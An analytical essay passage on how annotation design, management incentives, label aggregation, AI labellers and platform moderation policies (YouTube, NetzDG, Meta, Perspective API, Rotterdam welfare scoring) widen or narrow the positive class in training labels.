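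The gap would probably be a different size in an ordinary stream of comments, because the researchers deliberately chose items in which someone could argue that a banned feature was present, whereas most comments on a real forum are plainly harmless. The correct labels are also debatable. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgement as the target because an organisation wants to automate that judgement, but they call the correct method an open question. A strict manager could say that the lenient annotators had failed to apply the rule. Feature labels are therefore wider than the intended concept only if the organisation uses "violation" to mean what people mean when they judge the rule directly.

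### Why organisations ask about features

Feature questions are cheaper. In this study, people took longer to judge whether something broke the rule, and the researchers paid them slightly more for it. Feature labels can also be reused. A company that has already marked 100,000 comments for obscene language can apply those labels to next year's policy, or sell them to another company with a different policy. Balagopalan and colleagues think cheap, ready-made labels are attractive enough that regulation may be needed to counter their appeal. They strongly suspect that developers routinely train rule-enforcing systems on feature labels, but they couldn't prove it because so few developers disclose how they obtained their labels.

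Questions about features also look more objective than questions about guilt. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) makes a careful case for asking about features. Its annotators see guideline definitions and mark the ones that apply to a text. They never see the final classes, such as "hateful" and "not hateful", which a fixed mapping assigns afterwards. An annotator therefore can't settle on a verdict and then pick a guideline to fit it. One round of labelling can also serve several classification schemes.

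But hiding the verdict from annotators is close to the condition in which Balagopalan and colleagues found more violations. Ruggeri and colleagues did not test whether their method changes the number of positives. The method would help anyone who later suspects widening, since its records would show which guideline was bringing in the extra cases.

### How much the guidelines and the screen decide

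Even when the question is clear, an annotator may still have to guess what its words mean. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which collects annotators' own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one written standard. Three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement was low in the group that gave personal opinions (a kappa of 0.20) and much higher in the group that had detailed guidelines (0.78). The third group was also told to apply criteria but received only a short definition of hate speech, and it agreed about as little as the opinion group (0.15).

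So a platform that gives its annotators a one-sentence definition of "threat" is mostly recording their personal views, whatever it believes it is recording.

The two research teams use the word "descriptive" differently, which can confuse anyone who reads both.

| Question put to the annotator | Term in Röttger and colleagues | Term in Balagopalan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Descriptive | Descriptive |
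| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
| Does this comment contain obscene language? | No separate term | Descriptive |
| Does this comment break the forum's rules? | No separate term | Normative |

Even the layout of the screen can change how many items annotators label as positive. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a labelling task, all with the same 3,000 tweets and definitions. Annotators marked 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech when one screen asked about both hate speech and offensive language, and 33.5 percent when they judged their whole batch for hate speech before starting on offensive language. The share marked as offensive ranged from 51.6 to 59 percent. Models trained on the five sets of labels also made different predictions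 about new tweets.

The single screen gave the lowest rates for both labels. It also needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout. The cheapest design narrowed the class here, so we can't assume that saving money on annotation always widens it.

### When positives become rare

Annotators judge the comment about Saturday alongside the other items in their queue. The comment may look like a joke among serious threats, or sinister after a week of recipes and match reports.

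*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students whose dots kept the same mix of colours did not change their judgments.

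The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the drop was sudden. In one experiment they told some people to keep their idea of blue constant and offered others money to do so, but both groups still widened the category. When blue dots became more common instead, people narrowed it. The researchers found the same widening with more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see milder faces as threats, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

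Threats can become rare in annotators' queue because the platform has banned the worst users or installed a filter that removes obvious threats before a person sees them. If annotators behave like the people in these experiments, they will begin to mark milder comments as threats, and the recorded rate of threats will fall by less than the true rate.

Yet research on visual search had long found the opposite. When airport screeners or radiologists rarely see a weapon or a tumour, they miss more of them and become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference largely to feedback. After the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent, participants called fewer dots blue when they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more when they got no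 feedback. Each participant did both versions, and the order varied.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can monitor. Without feedback, people may notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. With feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots aren't blue, so they become stricter. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback version first stayed strict after the feedback stopped. The pattern only partly held in another study, where fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback but showed no shift without it.

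Annotators rarely learn whether a label was right, because usually no one has a better answer to check it against. Their situation resembles the condition in which people widened the category. But supervisors correct some labels, and Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of such occasional feedback are unknown.

Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), ask whether the widening is a general feature of how minds categorise. They point to earlier experiments in which it appeared when people judged women's body size but not men's, which suggests that social expectations play a part. They also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. On a test set with few cases of that category, the network favoured the common category, as people who receive feedback do. It found only 61 percent of the rare cases, though it was almost always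 right when it assigned the rare label.

The network is weaker evidence than the body-size experiments. It learned from the correct answers, so it is a better comparison for people who get feedback than for people who don't, and it was far simpler than the language models that now label text. None of these experiments followed professional moderators over a month of work. Still, they suggest another explanation for an auditor to consider if annotators widened the "threat" label just after a platform cleaned up its forum. The change might have happened only because threats became rarer, without annotators fearing they would miss one.

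### What managers decide

Annotators rarely choose their own categories. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks doing fieldwork at two companies that label images. They found that the interests and priorities of people higher up profoundly shaped the annotators' work, and that most people involved took the imposed categories for granted as a technical matter. This is good evidence about who draws the boundary, but they did not set out to measure whether categories grow, and a client's priorities could narrow a label as easily as widen it. It is clear how the management practices described next could widen labels, but there is little direct evidence of how often they do so in real annotation companies.

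#### "When in doubt, flag"

A rule for doubtful cases can change the positive class without changing any annotator's opinion. Suppose annotators look at 1,000 comments. They are sure that 40 are threats and 860 are harmless, and they are unsure about the other 100, of which 20 are threats. If the rule is to leave doubtful comments unflagged, they record 40 threats, all correct, and miss 20. If the rule is "when in doubt, flag", they record 140 and miss none, but precision falls to 60/140, or 43 percent.

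The finished dataset usually doesn't record the annotator's doubt, because the comment about Saturday gets the same 1 as "I know where you live and I'm coming to kill you". An "unsure" button would preserve it, as long as nobody later merges "unsure" with "threat".

Rules for doubtful cases can also narrow the positive class. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe the definitions used at Cisco AI Defense, which include a "conservatism" setting. For harassment it is set to "high", so a labeller should flag a conversation only if every required element is unambiguously present. Berlin and Swanda give a commercial reason to flag cautiously, which is that customers turn off a moderation system that blocks too many legitimate conversations. A company whose customers can easily see false alarms has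 an incentive to keep the class narrow.

#### Quality checks that mostly catch misses

Many companies check annotators by inserting test items with known answers into their work. The mix of test items can reward over-flagging even if the scoring treats missed threats and false alarms equally. Suppose a supervisor builds a test from past incidents, with 45 threats and 5 harmless comments, and sets the pass mark at 85 percent. An annotator who marks everything as a threat gets 45 out of 50, or 90 percent, and passes. A careful annotator who recognises all 5 harmless comments and 36 of the threats gets 82 percent and fails. If annotators who fail lose work, those who already flag readily will stay, and the others will learn to flag more.

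Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the basic mechanism. Schwark and colleagues (2012) gave people in a visual-search task false feedback that exaggerated how many targets they had missed. The participants then found more targets, but also raised more false alarms. A supervisor who points out only missed threats gives annotators a similarly lopsided picture, even if each correction is accurate. A more direct test would randomly assign annotators at one company to checks for both missed threats and false alarms, or for missed threats alone, and compare their labels on the same comments.

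#### Examples added after a scandal

Guidelines usually grow through examples. Suppose a platform leaves up the message "See you all tomorrow", and its author attacks a school the next day. The supervisor adds the message to the training slides as an example of a threat but leaves the written definition unchanged. Annotators then have to decide which other messages resemble it, and nearly all of those are harmless.

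One such example may do little, but scandals supply mostly positive examples, because newspapers report a threat that a platform missed far more readily than a joke it removed. Managers also find it awkward to delete an example associated with a tragedy. A guideline that changes only in response to scandals will therefore probably keep widening.

Choosing cases differently can avoid this. Staff at Cisco look for conversations on which AI models disagree, and every disagreement they investigate becomes a permanent ruling in the definition. These cases can lead to an exclusion as easily as an inclusion. The first version of the harassment definition was too narrow. On a test set, it missed 65 percent of the harassment and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of the other conversations. Many of the misses were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. After a series of small edits,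 the definition missed 48 percent and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent.

The new version caught more harassment with fewer false alarms. An edit that adds cases can therefore bring an overly narrow rule closer to the intended concept, which is not widening in the sense used here. Reviewers helped by rejecting proposed edits that went beyond the category's definition.

### How several answers become one label

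After the annotators finish, someone has to reduce their answers to a single column of 1s and 0s. This step can move the boundary as much as a new policy can, even though it looks like clerical work.

The simplest way an annotation task can widen the positive class is by merging categories. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) describes hate speech as an umbrella term that can cover abusive, offensive, misogynist, toxic and threatening language, as well as cyberbullying. If 1 percent of a platform's comments are threats and another 4 percent are insults, a merged "abuse" label covers 5 percent, and a model trained on it gets four examples of insults for every threat. The label is accurate when it is used to identify abuse, but it is too wide if another team uses it to look for threats.

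Berlin and Swanda describe a less obvious way that labels for chatbot conversations can merge different cases. A user may ask for a defamatory message about a colleague and get a refusal, so the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. Another user may innocently ask for a summary of a forum thread and receive the abuse it contains. A single "harassment" label would cover both, so a company using it to block harmful text would also block people whose requests the chatbot had already refused. Berlin and Swanda also calculate a combined label, but they record intent and content separately, so anyone using the data can still tell the two cases apart.

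The rule for combining annotators' votes can also widen the positive class. Suppose three people label each comment, and each wrongly marks 5 percent of harmless comments as harmful, independently of the others. If one vote is enough to make a comment positive, about 14 percent of harmless comments become positive. If the platform requires two votes, fewer than 1 percent do. Managers who worry about missing harmful comments may prefer the one-vote rule, and the annotators needn't know which rule applies.

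Training labels can also drop the grades that annotators gave. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had students grade requests to a chatbot for the AIMS dataset as "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". A request for a comedy sketch about refugees was graded "uncertain harmful", and a request for an insult about someone's hairy back was graded "completely harmful". For training, the researchers merged the two harmful grades into "harmful" and the two safe grades into "safe".

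Their cut runs through the middle of the scale, so uncertain requests can fall on either side. A company worried about missing harmful requests could put the cut just above "completely safe", and every uncertain request would then be labelled harmful. Suppose annotators grade 100 requests on the four-grade scale, and the grades, from safest to most harmful, get 50, 20, 15 and 15 requests. With these same annotations, the middle cut gives 30 positives and the lower cut gives 50.

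AIMS also shows how unstable labels are near the boundary. The researchers selected requests that an earlier group of models had found hard to classify, and the students labelled them without seeing the original dataset's labels. The new label differed for 27.5 percent of requests, changing from safe to harmful for 15.2 percent and from harmful to safe for 12.3 percent. The harmful class therefore grew by only about 3 percentage points, much less than a count of only the safe-to-harmful changes would suggest.

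### Long definitions and AI labellers

One remedy is to answer as many borderline questions as possible in the guidelines, but long guidelines are hard for people to use. Röttger and colleagues mention 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021. Berlin and Swanda argue that annotators can't keep so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition. They propose that language models do the labelling instead.

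Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, including exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. A model reads the whole document before it labels each conversation. The comment about Saturday probably has a real target, but the hostile intent is in doubt, so a model should leave it unflagged under the "high" setting.

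Berlin and Swanda gave three people and three leading models the same definitions and had them label 392 test conversations for harmful intent. For non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on 301 conversations per 1,000, and the models on 84. For harassment, the figures were much closer, at 43 and 38. On real ChatGPT conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition with the long one reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57.

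The improvement depends on the model. When GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, disagreed with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Nano had flagged the conversation 93 percent of the time. It often reacted to harmful words and ignored the exclusions, for instance by treating fictional characters as real targets. An organisation that chose the small model to save money could therefore widen its positive class without changing the definition.

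In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the earlier layout experiment under 12 task designs, with the definitions held constant. The designs varied, for example, in whether the model saw one tweet at a time or six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Models usually gave the same labels when a design was repeated (median kappa 0.91), but were less consistent across designs (0.76). Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53 percent.

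Few design changes shifted the labels in a predictable direction. Showing six tweets at once raised the hate-speech rate in three models and lowered it in four. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together made people mark fewer tweets as offensive but made the models mark more, so a test on human annotators can't replace a test on the model. The models' stated confidence didn't solve the problem, because it tracked their self-consistency better than their agreement with people.

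Because models differ in how readily they flag comments, incentives can also affect the labels through the choice of model. A company may test several models on a collection of known violations and keep the one that misses the fewest. If the collection contains few harmless comments, the company will probably choose a model with a low threshold for flagging. That model will then apply much the same threshold to millions of comments, and people may mistake its consistency for accuracy.

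A consistent label can also be too broad because its definition is too broad. When the test conversations included requests such as how to download a copyrighted movie for free, three of the four human annotators didn't mark them as non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda count this as human error, which is correct under their definition because it explicitly includes piracy. But if a customer buys the system to detect fraud and drug dealing, a label that reliably includes film piracy is broader than the customer wants. Agreement between models can't reveal this problem, because they all use the same definition.

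Even a long document leaves open the question of what to do when in doubt. Berlin and Swanda found that models interpret "high" and "moderate" conservatism differently, and that many of the remaining disagreements stemmed from how suspicious a model was of the user. A manager who wants more flags can change the conservatism setting, and the models could relabel the whole dataset by morning, whereas human annotators would need retraining. The change would at least be visible in the document's history. Running the old and new versions on the same anchor items, a fixed set of examples kept for this purpose, would show how many labels had changed.

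## Content moderation: removal decisions that become training data

Labels come from content moderation as well as paid annotation. When a platform removes a post, it records that the post broke a rule, and its engineers can use that record to train the next filter.

Suppose a football fan writes "We're going to murder you on Saturday" before a match, and a classifier gives the post a high threat score. A hurried reviewer confirms the flag, or a rule removes the post automatically, and the platform stores it with the reason "threat". Months later, engineers train a new classifier, using stored removals as positive examples and posts that stayed up as negative ones. If the removals include a thousand pieces of football banter like this one, the new classifier will probably score banter higher than the old one did. Scattered mistakes do less damage because they share no pattern for a classifier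 to learn.

Negative examples can be mislabeled too. Reviewers mostly see posts that the old classifier flagged or users reported, so a threat that everyone missed stays up and enters the training data as harmless. Training on these labels can therefore preserve missed threats as well as false alarms. It widens the positive class when the platform removes doubtful posts and records them all as certain violations.

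YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes human review as necessary for training the company's machine-learning systems. Each quarter, reviewers clear millions of videos that those systems flagged. These make valuable training examples because they show what harmless videos near the boundary look like. But when YouTube automatically removes a re-upload of a video it has already judged to be a violation, it gives the copy the original's removal reason where it can. One mistaken decision can therefore produce many positive labels.

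### Why appeals correct only part of the error

A platform can correct a wrong label when a user appeals and wins. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If users appeal 3 percent of removals and win half the time, roughly as they did on YouTube in mid-2020, the platform restores 15 posts. The other 85 wrongly removed posts stay in the training data as positives, so appeals lower the share of positives that are wrong only from 10 percent to 8.6 percent.

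People who appeal are also unlikely to be a random sample. Someone who makes videos for a living has more reason to contest a removal than someone who posted a joke, so appeals correct some kinds of mistake more often than others. The reviewer normally applies the platform's current operational definition, so if staff now count banter as a threat, an appeal over banter fails. Even a successful appeal helps the next classifier only if somebody changes the stored label when restoring the post.

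### YouTube in spring 2020

When the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home, YouTube let its automated systems remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that this would take down some videos that broke no rule. The alternative was to cut automated flagging back to what the remaining staff could check, which would have left more violations online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

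| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal count comes from Screen Rant, which adds that automated systems first flagged 10.85 million of the 11.4 million videos. The appeal numbers come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

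Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, even though their appeals were now twice as likely to succeed. The appeal rate alone would have shown little sign of trouble. It may have stayed steady partly because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for removals that no person had reviewed, which gave creators less reason to appeal.

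People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the 50 percent success rate can't be applied to all removals. But appeals reinstated only 1.4 percent of the removed videos, so if one removal in ten was a mistake, they corrected about one mistake in seven.

Child safety became the most common reason for removal, at 33.5 percent, according to MyJoyOnline. YouTube acknowledged that these removals included dares and other innocently posted videos that might endanger minors. In practice, YouTube had moved from removing videos when a reviewer found a violation towards removing them when its systems flagged a possible one.

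The immediate cause was a shortage of reviewers, not a new fine. YouTube still had to decide which mistake it would rather make, and it favoured false alarms most strongly on the subjects where a miss would be most damaging. The change was also partly reversible, since YouGov noted that YouTube had begun to bring human moderators back by September 2020. YouTube did not say in its announcement whether it would keep unreviewed removals out of its training data. If it used them, later classifiers may have learned from a standard that the company meant only for an emergency.

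### Do European laws cause over-removal?

Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is often cited as a law that makes platforms delete too much. It gave large platforms 24 hours to remove "obviously illegal" content and allowed fines of up to 50 million euros. In a commentary on the website of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, Leuzinger argues that when in doubt, platforms would rather delete a little too much than risk such a fine.

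NetzDG's fines gave platforms a reason to remove doubtful content, but the 50-million-euro maximum makes the pressure look greater than it was. The law punished systemic failures, so a platform did not risk the maximum fine over one doubtful comment. In the first half of 2023, Facebook received 124,597 complaints under the law and removed or blocked content in 13.1 percent of cases. YouTube received 193,131 and did so in about 16 percent. These figures are evidence against the claim that platforms deleted whatever people complained about, but they don't rule out over-removal, because many of the rejected complaints may have been groundless.

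The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to find out which comments disappear. The researchers chose 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to news media and politicians, 20 each in Germany, France and Sweden. For two weeks in each country, in June and July 2023, they downloaded the comments on recent posts every eight or ten minutes to see which ones were gone. Of the 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 disappeared. Lawyers from each country then judged whether the deleted comments were illegal, reading random samples of 1,000 per platform in Germany and France and all of the roughly 800 per platform in Sweden.

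| | Share of comments deleted | Share of examined deletions that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |

Depending on the sample, 56 to 83 percent of the deleted comments were what the researchers called general expressions of opinion, with nothing rude in them. The researchers suggest that NetzDG may explain why Germany had the highest share of deleted comments that were legal, but they concede that their data can't establish this.

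The study's biggest limitation is that it could not identify who had deleted a comment. Each deletion could have been made by the platform, the politician or newspaper running the page, or the person who wrote the comment. One of the study's examples of a deleted opinion is a Swedish comment about giving birth without anaesthetic, which its author may have regretted posting.

The comparison between countries is also weaker than it looks. NetzDG covered both platforms, yet German Facebook pages lost a smaller share of their comments than French ones, which the law didn't cover. The French figures include the days after police killed a 17-year-old, when heated public debate may have produced more illegal comments. The researchers also mention a 2020 study of five Danish media pages on Facebook, where only 1.1 percent of removed comments were illegal, the same share as on German YouTube, even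 though NetzDG didn't apply in Denmark.

A more basic objection to counting legal deletions as mistakes is that a platform may lawfully forbid far more than the criminal law does. Spam is usually legal, and it made up 29.5 percent of the deleted comments on the Swedish Facebook pages. Facebook also restricts legal nudity. Measuring how far the label has widened would require comparing each deletion with the platform's own rules, which the study did not analyse. Critics of NetzDG could reply that a platform might write broad rules so that it never has to decide whether a comment is illegal. That is plausible, but in that case the law has changed what the platform intends to remove, and the evidence would be in the history of its written rules.

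The lawyers examined only deleted comments, so the study can't show how much illegal speech stayed up. The think tank's suggestion that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal therefore goes further than its data.

The study can't settle the matter for the EU's Digital Services Act either, because the Act began to apply to the largest platforms only in late August 2023, after the researchers had finished. There is also evidence under the Act of the opposite error, in which platforms leave up content they should remove. In *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026), Appeals Centre Europe, a body set up under the Act to settle users' disputes, reports that the big platforms systematically fail to enforce their own hate-speech rules. The centre sees only the disputes that users bring to it, so it can't estimate how common either error is. For now, it is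 reasonable to think that these laws put some pressure on platforms to remove more, but nobody has measured how much legal speech platforms remove as a result.

### A rudeness score used as a measure of harm

Companies mostly keep their removal records internal, but the "toxicity" score of Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has spread much further outside the company. The score defines toxicity by rudeness, which suits a newspaper that wants civil comment pages. But that definition includes harmless swearing between friends and excludes a polite argument for expelling a minority, even though such an argument can be harmful.

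Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers tested the service itself in 83 of them, used it to measure online conversation in 50, to filter training data for language models in 29, and to evaluate such models in 61. Some researchers studying hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models used the toxicity score without mentioning that it measures something else. On tweets by members of the US Congress, for example, the score matched human judgements of incivility poorly, with an F1 (a measure combining precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) that never exceeded 0.33.

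Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

Using the same score to filter training data and to test the model hides the score's errors. Suppose Perspective gives a high toxicity score to a slur that a gay writer uses affectionately. A developer who filters the training data with Perspective discards the text, and the resulting model rarely produces anything like it. When the developer then tests the model with Perspective, its outputs get low toxicity scores. The test can't reveal that the filter removed harmless speech, because it makes the same mistake. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective over-flagged reclaimed slurs and African-American English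 but missed much of the hate directed at marginalised groups, so as a measure of harm, its positive class was too wide in some places and too narrow in others.

Researchers used the score because it was free, fast and well known, and once the main benchmarks used it, they needed it to compare their results with earlier ones. Fear of missing a threat had little to do with their choice. A free, convenient label can spread into uses for which it is too broad even if nobody faces a penalty for a miss.

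Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests for Perspective after February 2026 and will shut the service down after December 31, without helping users move to a replacement. Perspective's idea of toxicity will outlast it, since Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released. Detoxify's developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

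### Meta raises its bar

Incentives can also narrow the positive class. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would focus its filters on illegal and severe violations and require much higher confidence before taking content down. Meta would act on milder violations only after someone reported them. He said the trade-off was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts.

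Meta had reason to think its threshold for removing content was too low. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Meta then raised its automated thresholds, switched off some of its least accurate systems and in some cases required several reviews before a removal. Meta says it halved its mistakes in the United States within a quarter. By the middle of the year the reduction was more than 75 percent, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

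EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the same quarter of 2025, and actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. A fall in mistakes is less impressive when removals also fall, because a company that halves its removals and changes nothing else will also halve its mistakes. Social Media Today made this point about Meta's later figures.

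Precision is a fairer measure because it doesn't improve automatically when removals fall. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives around 91 and 92 percent for the end of June 2026. The estimate for December 2024 implies precision of 80 to 90 percent, so precision probably improved, though by less than "75 percent fewer mistakes" suggests. The comparison is rough because Meta may not have counted the same removals each time.

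Meta also judges its own accuracy. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that its staff label each item in a sample of removed content as violating or not, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. This measures agreement with Meta's current standard and leaves out everything Meta failed to remove.

Meta estimates how much it misses by again labelling a sample, this time to measure prevalence, the share of content views that are of violating material. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06 to 0.07 percent in late 2024 to 0.20 to 0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. By Meta's account, raising the bar explains only part of this increase. It attributes part of the first small rise to its work on reducing mistakes, a later increase largely to better reviewer training, which changed how staff labelled the samples, and the rise in 2026 to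 world events. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had already reported that retraining pushed up the same measure. Outsiders can't tell whether retrained staff recognise violations better or have started to count milder ones, so they can't tell how much of the increase is real.

Meta's written rules also changed in January 2025. SMEX, a digital-rights group, objects that Meta's reports of stable prevalence are misleading because the company changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech. Posts that Meta now allows no longer count as missed violations. The fall in removals therefore reflects both an announced change in what Meta prohibits and a higher threshold for enforcing its rules, and Meta's totals don't separate the two.

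Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that same month that Facebook had earlier faced "massive institutional pressure" to censor, The Post Millennial reported. By his account, that pressure had widened the category of content Facebook removed. Meta narrowed it days before a president who had long attacked the platforms for censorship took office, which suggests that wrongful removals had become more damaging to the company. But Zuckerberg had an interest in blaming outside pressure, and a mistake rate of 10 to 20 percent was a good reason to act under any president. EFF, a civil-liberties group with reservations about the new policy, agreed that automated flagging had caused many kinds of mistakes.

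### Scam advertisers and the 95 percent rule

The evidence about motive is better for advertising because internal documents leaked. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud (story reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta let suspicious-looking advertisers below that threshold keep advertising at higher prices, which it called "penalty bids".

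Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.95 makes sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. A high threshold has some justification, because a ban can ruin a small business. But the documents also show that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud. According to one document, scam ads with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than the cost of any regulatory settlement. In another, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In early 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. This limit included revenue lost from blocking scam ads as well as from blocking honest ones by mistake.

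Meta disputes this picture. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view, that the 0.15 percent figure was not a hard limit, and that penalty bids had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. He also called an internal estimate that 10 percent of 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods "rough and overly-inclusive". Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But we can't tell from that total where Meta sets the boundary for removal without also knowing how many scam ads it left running.

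The written policy was narrow too. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23 percent broke the rules. The rest, including promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". If Meta stored such ads as acceptable and trained a classifier on them, the positive class would narrow instead of widening, and the classifier would learn to allow ads for fake tickets.

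Meta's work on Chinese advertisers comes closest to a before-and-after test. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19 to 9 percent. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. Reuters found documents showing that Meta wanted to limit the "revenue impact" of a crackdown. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. The figures show that Meta was able to catch far more of these ads than it later did, though they don't establish its motive.

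Meta sent the police large numbers of doubtful child-abuse reports but demanded near certainty before banning a paying advertiser. The consequences for Meta can explain where it drew the line in each case, which general caution or carelessness can't easily do. A doubtful report does Meta little harm, while withholding a real one could lead to a fine or a scandal. With advertisers, a false alarm loses Meta a customer, while the victim of a missed scam bears most of the loss.

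Meta's threshold for banning an advertiser should therefore move if the costs of wrongly banning honest advertisers or leaving scammers change. The documents described a plan to concentrate enforcement on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon. Carrier Management (2025) reports an internal estimate that European and British rules making Meta liable for its users' scam losses could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. If banning an honest advertiser cost Meta $190 and leaving a scammer cost it $10, the result would be the 95 percent threshold. If liability raised the cost of leaving a scammer to $190, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. Meta would then ban many more advertisers, some of them honest, even though its definition of a scam had not changed.

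## Fraud scoring: how errors and overpayments come to be recorded as fraud

Meta and its critics disagree about how sure the company should be that an advertiser is deceiving people. In public benefits, cases can be labeled as fraud whether or not anyone intended to deceive, before anyone sets a threshold.

*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) gives the usual definition of welfare fraud as an intentional false statement or omission made to get benefits the person isn't eligible for. An overpayment shows only that the person wasn't eligible for the money. Suppose a woman on benefits takes a part-time job in March and reports it in June because she thought reports were due once a quarter. Her neighbour, also on benefits, takes the same job and hides it until the agency finds out in June. Both have been overpaid by the same amount for three months. To tell the two cases apart, someone has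 to find out what each of them knew and intended.

Proving that someone intended to deceive takes time, whereas a computer can calculate an overpayment by comparing two databases. An agency that saves effort by recording both fraud and mistaken overpayments as "fraud: yes" has widened its positive class to include errors, and a model trained on that column can't learn to distinguish them from fraud.

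### Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of those ranked highest. The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud" (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, *Suspicion Machines Methodology*). Investigators had found that half of these 12,707 people had broken the law, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

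Recipients can easily break this law by accident because they must promptly report even small changes in their finances or living situation, through a process that many of them don't understand. Rotterdam itself says that many violations arise this way. The training label nevertheless did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud.

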